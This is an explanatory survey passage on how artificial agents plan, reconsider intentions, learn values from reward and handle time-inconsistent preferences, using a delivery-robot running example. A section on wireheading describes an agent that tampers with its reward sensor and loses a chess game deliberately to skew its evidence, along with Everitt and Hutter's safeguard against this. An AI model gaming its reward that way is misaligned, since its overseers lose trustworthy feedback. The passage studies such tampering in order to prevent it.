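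Pollock's larger aim was to build a reasoning agent, in a long-running project called OSCAR. He reports that the program could reason in real time about what it perceived, about change and causes, and about probabilities, while holding about 100,000 background beliefs. He had not yet built a planner based on master plans. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher David Hitchcock prefers OSCAR's seven-part model of practical reasoning to simpler models built from beliefs, desires and intentions. But he criticises it as solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock nevertheless places OSCAR in the same general family as those simpler models. Their designers objected to expected-value planning for a different reason.

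### Committing to a plan

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that an agent with limited time should commit itself to plans and let those plans limit what it thinks about next. Thinking takes time, and more complicated comparisons take longer. The world may change before the agent has finished, and the change may undermine the assumptions behind its calculation. An agent that works out its best plan afresh at every moment therefore risks acting late or acting on an out-of-date answer.

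The delivery robot's short route has an expected value 0.8 higher than the long one. If each full recalculation delays the part enough to reduce the expected value by 0.1, eight recalculations eliminate the advantage.

The design is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately and organises the intentions into plans. The agent also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions achieve which effects. An intention differs from a desire because the agent has settled on it. A robot may want both to deliver a part and to save its battery, but once it intends to deliver the part by noon, it stops weighing that against everything else it could do.

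Four processes work on these stores:

- The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in plans that are still incomplete, such as a route for the delivery.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options when something in the surroundings changes, for example when a crate appears in the loading bay.
- The filter removes options that conflict with what the agent already intends.
- Deliberation weighs the options that are left and turns the choice into a new intention.

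Plans in this design are deliberately incomplete. The robot can decide to deliver the part before it decides how, and it needn't work out details that may change. Incomplete plans also conflict with fewer options. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a person who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, as long as the plan doesn't require paying in cash, because they could use a credit card.

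The filter saves effort only if running it takes much less computation than deliberating. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A crude filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with the plan, or block one that does not.

The filter cannot exclude every option that conflicts with the current plan, because the agent made its plans without knowing everything that would happen. The architecture therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers such an option anyway. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when the option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it keeps to the plan.

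They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a faulty screen by replacing its display tube, and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the decision took too long |
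| The old tube can be repaired but is near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the inferior tube. Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault, because finding and fitting the better one would have taken more effort than the improvement was worth.

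No override can get every case right. If one prompted deliberation only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option. A quick check is useful because it avoids most of the work of deliberating, so it will sometimes disagree with what deliberation would have concluded. Making Rosie more cautious reduces the number of missed opportunities but wastes more time. Designers have to choose the balance to suit the robot's work. Expensive tubes, for instance, justify reconsidering more often.

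### When to reopen a plan

Bratman and colleagues did not specify the conditions for an override. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani reviews the attempts to specify them. Several use Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes appear.

Pollack and Ringuette built a Tileworld agent on the BDI design. One version of its deliberation divides a hole's score by the sum of the agent's distance from the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. The override uses a simpler test and reopens the decision if a new hole's score exceeds the current hole's by more than a fixed amount.

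Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 8 points that is four steps away and needs one tile, which is two steps from the hole. When the agent deliberates, it values this hole at 8 / (4 + 4) = 1. A new hole worth 10 points then appears twelve steps away, with its tile four steps from it. The agent would value the new hole at 10 / (12 + 8) = 0.5. If the override's threshold is 1 point, the agent stops to deliberate because the new hole is worth 2 points more, and then decides to carry on. Although the check took little computation, it caused a needless deliberation.

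Kinny and Georgeff compared agents on a changing grid that reconsidered their plans at every tick, after several ticks, or only after finishing their current plan. Agents that never reconsidered midway did better when the grid changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast. How often an agent should recalculate therefore depends on its surroundings, and doing so at every step can be the right policy. Cariani accepts these results but thinks that an agent should respond to what has changed rather than to the passage of time.

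A natural way to generalise the Tileworld check is to reopen a plan whenever some alternative is much more desirable overall. Cariani objects that working out overall desirability is most of what deliberation does, so the check would save almost no effort. Another approach has the agent estimate the value of deliberating and compare it with the value of carrying on. In one such model, by Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from places on the grid by the number of new holes, and reopens the decision if the result is no greater than the distance to the intended hole. Cariani replies that this is a rough test of the surroundings, and that describing it as reasoning about reasoning adds nothing.

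His own proposal is to check a few of the factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its determinants, using only those the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. For each determinant *d* there is a threshold τ. The agent reopens its plan if, for at least one of them,

*d*(alternative) − *d*(current intention) > τ.

The alternative must also answer the same question as the current intention, such as which route to take. Suppose the delivery robot has 120 metres left on the long route when the caretaker reports that the corridor door is open. The corridor route from there is 60 metres. If the threshold for distance is a saving of 40 metres, the robot deliberates. The check determines only whether the robot deliberates, so it may still keep to the long route, perhaps because the corridor floor is wet.

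An agent might not calculate its desires from a list of factors, for example if a neural network produces its scores. Cariani suggests that such an agent could keep a rough model of its own utility function for the check and use the full function to deliberate.

The proposal would fail in some predictable cases. A route that is slightly shorter, smoother and safer might be much better overall without passing any single threshold. A shortcut down a flight of stairs would always pass the distance threshold, though a robot on wheels should never take it. The crate in the loading bay makes the long route worth taking but no shorter, so the check could miss it unless the designer has included jobs on the way among the determinants. Cariani has not tested the rule in simulation and calls for comparisons of that kind.

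Decision theorists can accept much of this. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy 2007) points out that standard decision theory describes an ideal agent that can solve any decision problem without effort. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, wrote that he and others "deliberately pretend that consideration costs the person nothing". He considered treating deliberation as an action that itself takes effort, but suspected that this would lead to an endless regress, since deciding whether to deliberate also takes deliberation. A fixed check that takes little computation avoids the regress because the agent runs it without first deciding whether to.

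Van Hees and Roy argue that most intentions add nothing to the plan an ideal agent has already worked out. An intention can break a tie between two equally good plans, but otherwise the agent would reach the same answer if it recalculated. Their argument excludes cases in which merely having an intention has effects of its own. It suggests that Bratman and colleagues have found a problem with how often limited agents should calculate expected value, not with expected value as a standard.

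Expected value still matters when a designer sets the thresholds. Bratman later conjectured that AI designers might do well to use a two-tier approach, judging an agent's habits of reconsidering by their results. A designer could run the delivery robot for a month at each of several thresholds and keep the threshold with the best average score. The robot would then follow its plans without constantly recalculating, because the designer had found that this gave the highest expected value.

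### Later choices that follow different values

So far the robot's utilities have stayed the same throughout the trip. If they change on the way, the robot may not carry out the plan that looked best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves an agent's concerns badly, even though each choice seems well suited to them.

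In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz analysed how some ways of discounting the future make an agent reverse its ranking of two later events as the earlier one gets close. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives an example in which the cost of a task rises each day and the agent gives extra weight to any cost it must bear immediately. Suppose the true cost is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, the last possible day, and the agent counts an immediate cost double.

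On Thursday, the agent judges the burden of doing the task at once to be 2 and the burden of doing it on Friday to be 1.5, so it plans to wait until Friday. But on Friday, doing it at once feels like 3 and doing it on Saturday feels like 2.25, so the agent waits again. It ends up doing the task on Saturday, when the burden is greatest, although it originally planned to do it on Friday. If it had foreseen on Thursday that it would delay again, it would have compared 2 for Thursday with 2.25 for Saturday and done the task immediately.

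Strotz, Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen helped develop the distinctions researchers now use for agents in this position. The agent that puts off its task is naive, like the planner in the Ulysses story who counts on sailing home. A naive agent makes a new plan at each step, using its new values. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, so it would do the task on Thursday. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even when its later values favour something else.

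A resolute agent keeps to its plan even though it could still abandon it. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied to the mast, so he had no choice left when he heard the sirens. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), a mathematical treatment of when to stop a process, has a "pre-committed" agent in place of the resolute one, defined by its ability to commit itself to a predetermined plan.

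Suppose the robot's decision tree also lets it give up the delivery at the locked door and go to recharge. By the robot's present values, this option is worth 1, since a full battery is some use. But by the time the robot reaches the door, its ranking will have changed, and it will prefer recharging to every other option there.

```
Choose a route
├─ Long route ................................ 8
└─ Short route
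   ├─ Door open (probability 0.7) ............ 10
   └─ Door locked (probability 0.3)
      ├─ Wait for the caretaker .............. 4
      ├─ Go round by the loading bay ......... 6
      └─ Go and recharge ..................... 1  (preferred on arrival)
```

The naive robot expects to go round if it finds the door locked, so it still values the short route at 8.8 and takes it. On three trips in ten, it finds the door locked and goes off to recharge instead.

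The sophisticated robot predicts this. It values the short route at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, so it takes the long route, which is worth 8. The naive robot does worse by 0.7 on average, measured by the values both robots have at the start.

The two robots choose different routes although they have the same utilities and the same beliefs about the door. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes a similar point about inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior. An observer who saw the second robot avoid the corridor might conclude that it disliked corridors, when it was avoiding its own later choice.

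The resolute robot takes the short route, intending to go round if the door is locked. If it is locked, the robot goes round, even though it would by then prefer to recharge. It gets the full 8.8 that the naive robot only expected. The sophisticated robot could get the same result by having someone switch off the charger until noon. By its present values, that would be worth doing if it meant giving up less than 0.8, the difference between 8.8 and 8.

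### Whether an agent can be resolute

Critics doubt that the resolute robot has any reason to go round. When it reaches the locked door, it has already chosen its route and can't change that choice. It now values recharging most, and its earlier plan to do something else doesn't make going round any more valuable by its current values.

The resolute robot might go round because it has come to value keeping to its plans. In that case, it no longer prefers to recharge when it reaches the door, so the example has changed. A sophisticated robot with the same values would predict that it would go round, and would count 8.8 too. If the resolute robot goes round while still preferring, all things considered, to recharge, it acts against its own ranking of the options. The critics conclude that resolute choice is either sophisticated choice with different utilities or a failure to choose what the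 agent values most.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 raises the same difficulty. A billionaire offers a large prize to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness and no lasting harm. The prize depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon the person has nothing to gain by drinking. Someone who knows this in advance will find it hard to form the intention. Van Hees and Roy attribute the puzzle to a conflict between the requirement to act consistently with one's intentions and the requirement to maximise one's payoff. They argue that standard decision theory cannot even represent this conflict without an extension.

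Supporters of resolute choice reply that an agent's successive selves can cooperate. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets McClennen's idea this way and applies it to agents that rank gambles by some standard other than expected utility. Such agents may choose a plan that is worse than another in every respect, be exploited by money pumps, or pay to avoid information. Jaffray proposes forms of resolute choice that prevent these problems and that a computer can still calculate.

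The drawback is that these agents can no longer solve each subtree separately, because what they should do at a later node depends on the plan they started with. The resolute delivery robot avoids this difficulty, since it can work backwards through the whole tree using its original utilities, but it has a problem carrying out the plan. Cooperation gives the robot at the locked door a reason to go round only if it cares about future trips and expects that keeping to the plan today will make it more likely to keep to its plans on those trips. Neither condition need hold if the robot is making a single delivery.

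People sometimes behave as if they were resolute. The experiment in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* recorded what subjects chose and how they valued the options. Slightly more subjects were naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This counts against treating resolute choice as impossible in practice, but it doesn't answer the critics, who can say that subjects who kept to their plans had come to value doing so.

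A designer can build some of this resolve into a machine's program. A BDI robot that reaches the locked door already intends to go round, and its filter removes the option of recharging because recharging conflicts with that intention. The robot carries out the plan as long as nothing triggers the override. But if the override checks battery level so that the robot can respond to a real emergency, a chance to recharge may well reopen the decision. The robot will then deliberate with its later values, abandon the plan and go to the charger.

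The robot needn't be certain of its resolve to benefit from it. If it goes round on a fraction *r* of the occasions when the door is locked, and recharges on the others, the short route is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (6*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*)) = 7.3 + 1.5*r*.

This exceeds 8 when *r* is above about 0.47. So if a robot has kept to its plan at more than half of the locked doors it has met, it has some evidence that the short route is better, whatever explains its record.

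## How agents learn values from reward

In the examples so far, a designer supplied the delivery robot's scores for each outcome. A learning agent has to work out these scores from experience, which is difficult mainly because rewards are delayed. The robot has to connect the reward it gets from the scanner on the workshop bench to a route it chose several minutes earlier.

One solution is to wait until the trip ends. The robot then adds up the reward that followed each place it passed through, and moves its estimate for that place some way towards the total. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimates during the trip instead. After each step, the agent updates its estimate for the state it has just left, using the reward it received and its existing estimate for the state it has reached. In their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*,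 Sutton and Barto call this the central and novel idea of reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning requires no world model, because the agent learns from what happens to it.

### One step of temporal-difference learning

The simplest version in *Temporal-Difference Learning* goes by the name TD(0) and uses the rule

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the state the agent left, *s*′ is the state it reached, and *r* is the reward it received on the way. As before, γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α scales each correction. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step.

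Suppose the agent's estimate for a state is 5. It takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state with an estimate of 6. If the discount factor is 0.9, the step suggests that the first state was worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of the error to its estimate, which becomes 5.14. If the agent repeats the step with the same result, the error is 1.26 and the estimate rises to 5.266. A low learning rate stops one lucky step from changing the estimate much, but it makes learning slow.

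The figure of 6 is itself only an estimate and may be wrong. The method works because the estimates closest to the reward improve first, and the others then improve by copying from them. Suppose the delivery robot starts with estimates of 0 everywhere, finds the corridor door open on its first three trips and earns 100 each time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, its estimates change like this:

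| After trip | Junction | Corridor entrance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 27.1 |

On the first trip, the robot left the junction for a place it still valued at 0, so it learned nothing about the junction. A Monte Carlo method would have raised both estimates to 10. But temporal-difference learning has an advantage when several routes pass through the same place. If the robot later finds another way to the corridor entrance, it can immediately use everything it has learned about the entrance. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program used a version of temporal-difference learning, correcting its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next.

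To choose between actions without a world model, an agent needs an estimate for each action in each state, usually written *Q*(*s*, *a*). Q-learning updates these with the rule above, using the estimate for the best action in the next state, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent actually chooses there. The results differ when the agent sometimes explores by picking an action at random. In the example, suppose the best action in the next state has an estimate of 6, but the agent tries another action with an estimate of 2. Q-learning still raises the first estimate from 5 to 5.14. SARSA calculates an error of 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −2.2 and lowers it to 4.78.

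Q-learning estimates the reward an agent would get if it made the best choices from then on, while SARSA estimates the reward it would get if it kept exploring. Two agents with the same reward function and the same experience can therefore hold different value estimates without either algorithm being wrong.

### Balancing a pole

Researchers have tested these methods on pole balancing since the early 1980s. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a short track. At each time step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the classic version, the agent's only feedback is a failure signal when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart reaches the end of the track.

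Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, describe this as a difficult credit-assignment problem: the agent has to work out which of its many actions caused the result. If the pole falls at step 400, it may already have been too late to save it by step 380, in which case the last 20 pushes did not cause the failure.

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a learner built from two simple units loosely modelled on neurons. The associative search element chooses the pushes, and the adaptive critic element learns to predict failure. The program sorts states into 162 boxes, using three ranges for the cart's position, three for its velocity, six for the pole's angle and three for its angular velocity. For each box, the search element stores a tendency to push left or right, and the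 critic stores a prediction.

The critic learns by temporal differences. The reward is −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so a prediction near 0 means the pole is safe and one near −1 means it is about to fall. The critic's error acts as an internal reward, which the search element receives at every step. Suppose a push moves the cart from a box with a prediction of −0.2 to one with a prediction of −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the internal reward is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − (−0.2) = −0.275. The search element becomes less likely to repeat its recent pushes, even though the pole is still up.

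If the pole then falls while the system is in a box with a prediction of −0.9, the internal reward is only −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1. The critic had predicted this failure, so the pushes that led up to it have already received most of the penalty.

An older program called BOXES also divided the states into boxes, but it had no critic. After each failure, it penalised the boxes it had passed through, the most recent ones most heavily. It needed 600 trials before it could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps. Barto and colleagues' learner balanced it for more than 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes at 50 steps a second, within 100 trials. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the critic made learning much faster.

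The boxes also helped, because the designers who drew them had already decided which differences between states the learner would notice. Anderson later replaced the boxes with neural networks that received the four measurements directly, and that version needed about 8,000 trials.

*Looking Back on the Actor–Critic Architecture* (2021), a retrospective by the same three researchers, uses the modern name for the design. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic supplies the value estimates that train the actor.

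The task that Barto and colleagues used has become a standard benchmark. Software kits for reinforcement learning include it under the name CartPole, and programmers often use it to check that a new algorithm works at all before trying harder tasks. Current methods can solve it within a few hundred trials on an ordinary computer, so solving it is only weak evidence that a method is powerful.

Many of these newer versions give a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, instead of −1 for failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the pole never falls has a value of 100 in the newer version and 0 in the older one. If the pole will fall after 69 more safe steps, the values are about 50 and −0.5. The new value is always 100 plus 100 times the old one, so both rewards rank the ways of balancing in the same order. An observer who compared only the two critics' value estimates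 might wrongly conclude that the agents had different objectives.

Pole balancing is a clear example of estimates changing while the objective stays fixed, since failure counts as −1 in every trial. The task is too simple for studying other questions about an agent's values. The agent has only one thing to avoid, so it never has to trade one goal against another. The failure signal always accompanies a fall, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it would keep the pole up if the signal stopped. None of its actions can alter the signal or its own learning rule, so experiments on interference with reward need a richer setting.

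### Stored values and computed values

The pole balancer is a model-free agent. It stores estimates and tendencies built up from experience, and looks up the relevant ones when it acts. A model-based agent stores a world model and the reward it expects from each outcome, and computes the values of its actions when it needs them. The delivery robot did this when it worked back through its decision tree.

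The difference between model-free and model-based agents shows when an outcome loses its value. Suppose two robots, one of each kind, can take parts to the workshop for a reward of 10 or to the paint shop for a reward of 6. After months of practice, both choose the workshop. Then the factory scraps the workshop's machine, and parts delivered there earn 0. A technician carries each robot to the workshop bench, so that neither travels the route itself, and lets it scan parts until it has learned the new reward.

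The next morning, the model-based robot predicts that turning towards the workshop will lead to the bench, where the reward is now 0, so it goes to the paint shop. The model-free robot's estimate for the same turn is still 10, because it has not made that turn since the change, so it goes to the workshop. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, its estimate falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90 over five useless deliveries before it switches to the paint shop.

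Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation, and use it to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour in animals. A single day's behaviour can be misleading, because the model-free robot looks as if it still values supplying the workshop when its reward function assigns that no value and the robot is acting on an outdated estimate. Its owner would need another explanation only if the robot kept going there for hundreds of trips, perhaps that it had come to value a subgoal for its own sake.

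The model-based robot is flexible, but it needs computation at every decision, and an error in its model can make it choose badly however much experience it has had. Many agents therefore combine the two methods. A robot that stores estimates but also has a model could simulate the workshop trip five times overnight, update its estimate from the simulated trips, and go straight to the paint shop in the morning. AlphaZero also combines them, so if an outcome lost its value, it would adjust immediately only where its search reached that outcome. Elsewhere, its network's estimates would be out of date.

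Combinations like these make it hard to separate model-based from model-free agents. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers struggle to define the two precisely, although a few exact definitions exist. They attribute this to the field modelling environments in detail without developing a standard model of the agent.

### Goals that reward can't express

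Abel and colleagues also question the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. They draw on a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues about Markov reward functions, which score each step without regard to earlier history. Such a function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition, which, roughly speaking, fixes how much less a difference between two outcomes matters when both are delayed by one step.

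Some philosophers doubt the first axiom, Completeness, because they think nobody can rank certain values, such as happiness and justice. Abel and colleagues give the everyday example of comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. A designer who wants the delivery robot to be both fast and gentle, but has no view about how much speed to give up for gentleness, has to choose a trade-off anyway before writing the reward. Other researchers have proved that Markov rewards can't express some goals that involve several criteria or a particular attitude to risk.

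Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they are assuming when they write a reward function, and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as preferences or constraints. They don't propose giving up reward.

### Uncertainty about the utility function

Even if a suitable utility function exists, the designer may not know what it is. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent could start out uncertain and learn it. In a passage quoted by *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, he describes giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one that depends on the agent's history. The value of an action *a* is then

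Σ over histories *h* of P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ over candidates *u* of P(*u* | *h*) *u*(*h*)].

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the foreman cares more about speed or about careful handling. It gives speed a probability of 0.7 and careful handling 0.3. The corridor is fast but has a bumpy floor.

| Route | Score if speed matters | Score if care matters | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
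| Corridor | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Loading bay | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |

The robot takes the corridor, and the foreman complains about a scratch. The robot gives such a complaint a probability of 0.1 if the foreman mainly wants speed and 0.6 if he mainly wants care. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "speed" falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28. The corridor is now worth 4.24 and the loading bay 8.16, so the robot takes the next part via the loading bay.

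The robot could also have asked the foreman before its first trip. Assuming he always answers truthfully, it would have taken the corridor if he said "speed" and the loading bay if he said "care". Its expected value would have been 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, which is 2.1 more than without asking.

This calculation works only if the robot scores each possible future with the probabilities it will have by then. *Value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a drone delivering a sandwich, which must judge its actions by the utility function it will have after acting. If the delivery robot scored everything with its present probabilities, the corridor would score 7.6 and the loading bay 6.9 whatever the foreman said. Asking would then be worth 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 6.9 = 7.39, less than the 7.6 for taking the corridor without asking, so the robot would prefer not to ask.

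Dewey's agent may seem to change its utility function as it learns. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that it doesn't, because the mixture

*U*(*h*) = Σ over candidates *u* of P(*u* | *h*) *u*(*h*)

is itself a single utility function over histories. In the example, *U* gives 10 to the history in which the robot asks, hears "speed" and takes the corridor, and 2 to the one in which it asks, hears "care" and takes the corridor. Both numbers were fixed before the robot asked. Hearing the answer tells the robot which kind of history it is in.

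Hibbard's remark means that learning can't correct every mistake in the design. The list of candidates and the rule for interpreting evidence are both part of *U*. If the designer wrongly made complaints count as evidence that the foreman is in a hurry, the robot would go back to the bumpy corridor after each complaint, and it would be right to do so by its own standard. If none of the candidates gave any weight to noise, the robot would never learn to be quiet, however much evidence it received.

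*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent might learn from people's preferences and choices in two tasks. The agent first infers from preferences how well each outcome serves each value, such as speed or care. It then infers from a person's choices how that person combines the values. The learned function need not match the one behind the person's choices, as long as both represent the same value system.

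*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that this kind of research has overlooked the connections between values, because a utility function leaves them out. People often value one thing because it serves another. For example, a foreman might want parts by noon only because a machine starts then. A robot that knows this can work out that 12.30 is early enough when the machine starts at one. A robot that has learned only a score for each delivery time would need new evidence to reach that conclusion.

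### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider Dewey's proposal too vague and offer a concrete version. The agent serves a principal, a person or program whose utility function it doesn't know. When the agent's action brings about a state *s*, the principal sends a reward equal to the utility of *s*. If the agent receives a reward *r*, it rules out every candidate utility function that gives *s* a utility other than *r*, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

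The value of an action in this scheme, called value reinforcement learning, is

*V*(*a*) = Σ over *s*, *r* and *u* of *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*).

*B* stands for the agent's predictions about states and rewards, and *C* for its beliefs about the utility function. These steps alone don't improve on ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the agent has seen *r*, every remaining candidate utility function assigns the state the value *r*, so maximising expected utility is equivalent to maximising expected reward, and the agent would still gain by tampering with its reward sensor.

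In a chess example of this problem, the agent has two candidate utility functions. The first, which is the true one and has a probability of 2/3, values a loss at −1. The second, which has a probability of 1/3, values a loss at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent can also set its sensor to always read 1. If it does this and then loses, the reading rules out the first candidate, so the agent values the loss at 1. Because this is better than the 0 it would get for a neutral position, the agent arranges to receive evidence for the candidate that is easier to satisfy, and loses deliberately.

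*Value learners and wireheading* is more optimistic about Dewey's agent, arguing that its utility function changes through an abstract process that the agent can't physically alter. But the chess agent tampers with its evidence and then updates its beliefs on that evidence exactly as designed, so it doesn't need to alter the process.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent compares the probability it predicts for each reward, *B*(*r* | *s*), with the probability that its beliefs about utility imply, *C*(*r* | *s*). It may take the action only if the two match. When losing with the sensor fixed, the agent is certain that it will see a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility imply a probability of only 1/3 for that reward, so the restriction rules this action out. Losing with a working sensor is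 allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The restricted agent can still learn. Before an honest loss, it expects a two-thirds chance of becoming certain of the first candidate and a one-third chance of becoming certain of the second. On average, that matches its present beliefs, although the actual result will change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

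They also ran a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: working, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent had ten candidate utility functions and worked out their prior probabilities from two states in which the sensor was known to work. For most choices of the simulation's parameters, the restriction allowed the agent to choose only states with a working sensor.

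The restriction removes the agent's incentive to tamper with the sensor but doesn't guarantee that the sensor works. In the chess example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in a neutral position, because both candidates predict a reward of 0 there. The agent might still jam the sensor by accident, or somebody else might jam it. The designer also has to provide beliefs about utility that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter have only tentative methods for finding such beliefs.

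Everitt and Hutter's proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that acts repeatedly would have more opportunities to manipulate what it learns. An agent that learns from a person's actions or advice could also misrepresent that evidence to itself. Everitt and Hutter expect that their restriction could be adapted to these cases but have not shown it.

Hibbard's design deals with a related problem by separating learning from action. In the first stage, one agent only observes while safe surrogate agents act in its place. Once that agent's model of the environment is accurate enough, a second agent begins to act.

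### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

Each of these methods assigns numbers to states, actions or histories, so it first needs a way to determine which situations count as different. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of the values of people, and of agents with similar limits, are already present in how they divide up the possibilities.

How an agent divides its world into states can affect what it does, even if its reward function stays the same. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on half of all days. The corridor scores 10 when it is dry and 2 when it is wet, and the loading bay always scores 7. A robot that treats the corridor as one state estimates its value at 6 and always uses the loading bay. A robot that distinguishes wet days from dry ones uses the corridor on dry days and the loading bay on wet days, and averages 0.5 × 10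 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5.

One way to judge a division is by the expected utility of the best plan the agent could make with it, minus a penalty for the computation. Aronowitz takes this method from cognitive science. The finer division is better here if its penalty is less than 1.5. When a designer starts from a reward function and chooses the division this way, the division merely reflects the agent's values. In Aronowitz's example of robots in a hedge maze, a robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that looks for the exit needs only a floor plan. Somebody who saw only their maps could guess which robot did which job, because each map was chosen to suit a reward that was already set.

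People's ways of dividing up their options have other sources. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a committed atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, although she no longer believes in keeping them apart. She divides meals this way because of her past values, not her present ones. The question affects what she eats, since she might have chosen differently if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy.

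Aronowitz supports this with experiments in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction. French tends to use a new verb at that point, while German often keeps the same one. She adds that divisions may reasonably lag behind values, because redrawing them after every change of mind would take a lot of computation and the agent would have to translate its existing knowledge into the new categories.

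Aronowitz concludes that the categories a person uses are part of what that person values. In another of her examples, Hamza always picks the option best for birds. He compares windows by whether they have single or double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. On the usual view, he values birds and should improve his categories. Aronowitz regards him as ambivalent and thinks he could become consistent by changing either his categories or his explicit values. By the same reasoning, someone who picks up a bird-watching brother's categories through habit gains some reason to start caring about birds. She isn't sure readers will find this verdict intuitive.

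The evidence doesn't fully support her conclusion. The experiments show that people divide events in ways their current goals don't explain, but that doesn't mean French speakers care more about changes of direction. Hamza might also call his choice of window a mistake once somebody pointed it out, which would suggest poor planning more than mixed values.

Aronowitz accepts that for some artificial agents, such as the maze robots, the division only reflects the reward. Her argument has more force for a machine that brings its categories from an earlier job, because the priorities of that job still limit what it can learn to prefer under a new reward function. Suppose the delivery robot used to work in a hospital, where it learned to distinguish visiting hours from the rest of the day. Its new owner rewards it for delivering parts before noon. If visiting hours ran from ten until two, the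 robot can't tell 11.30 from 12.30, so it can't learn to hurry at one time and take the slower route at the other.

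## How agents can be built to revise their own values

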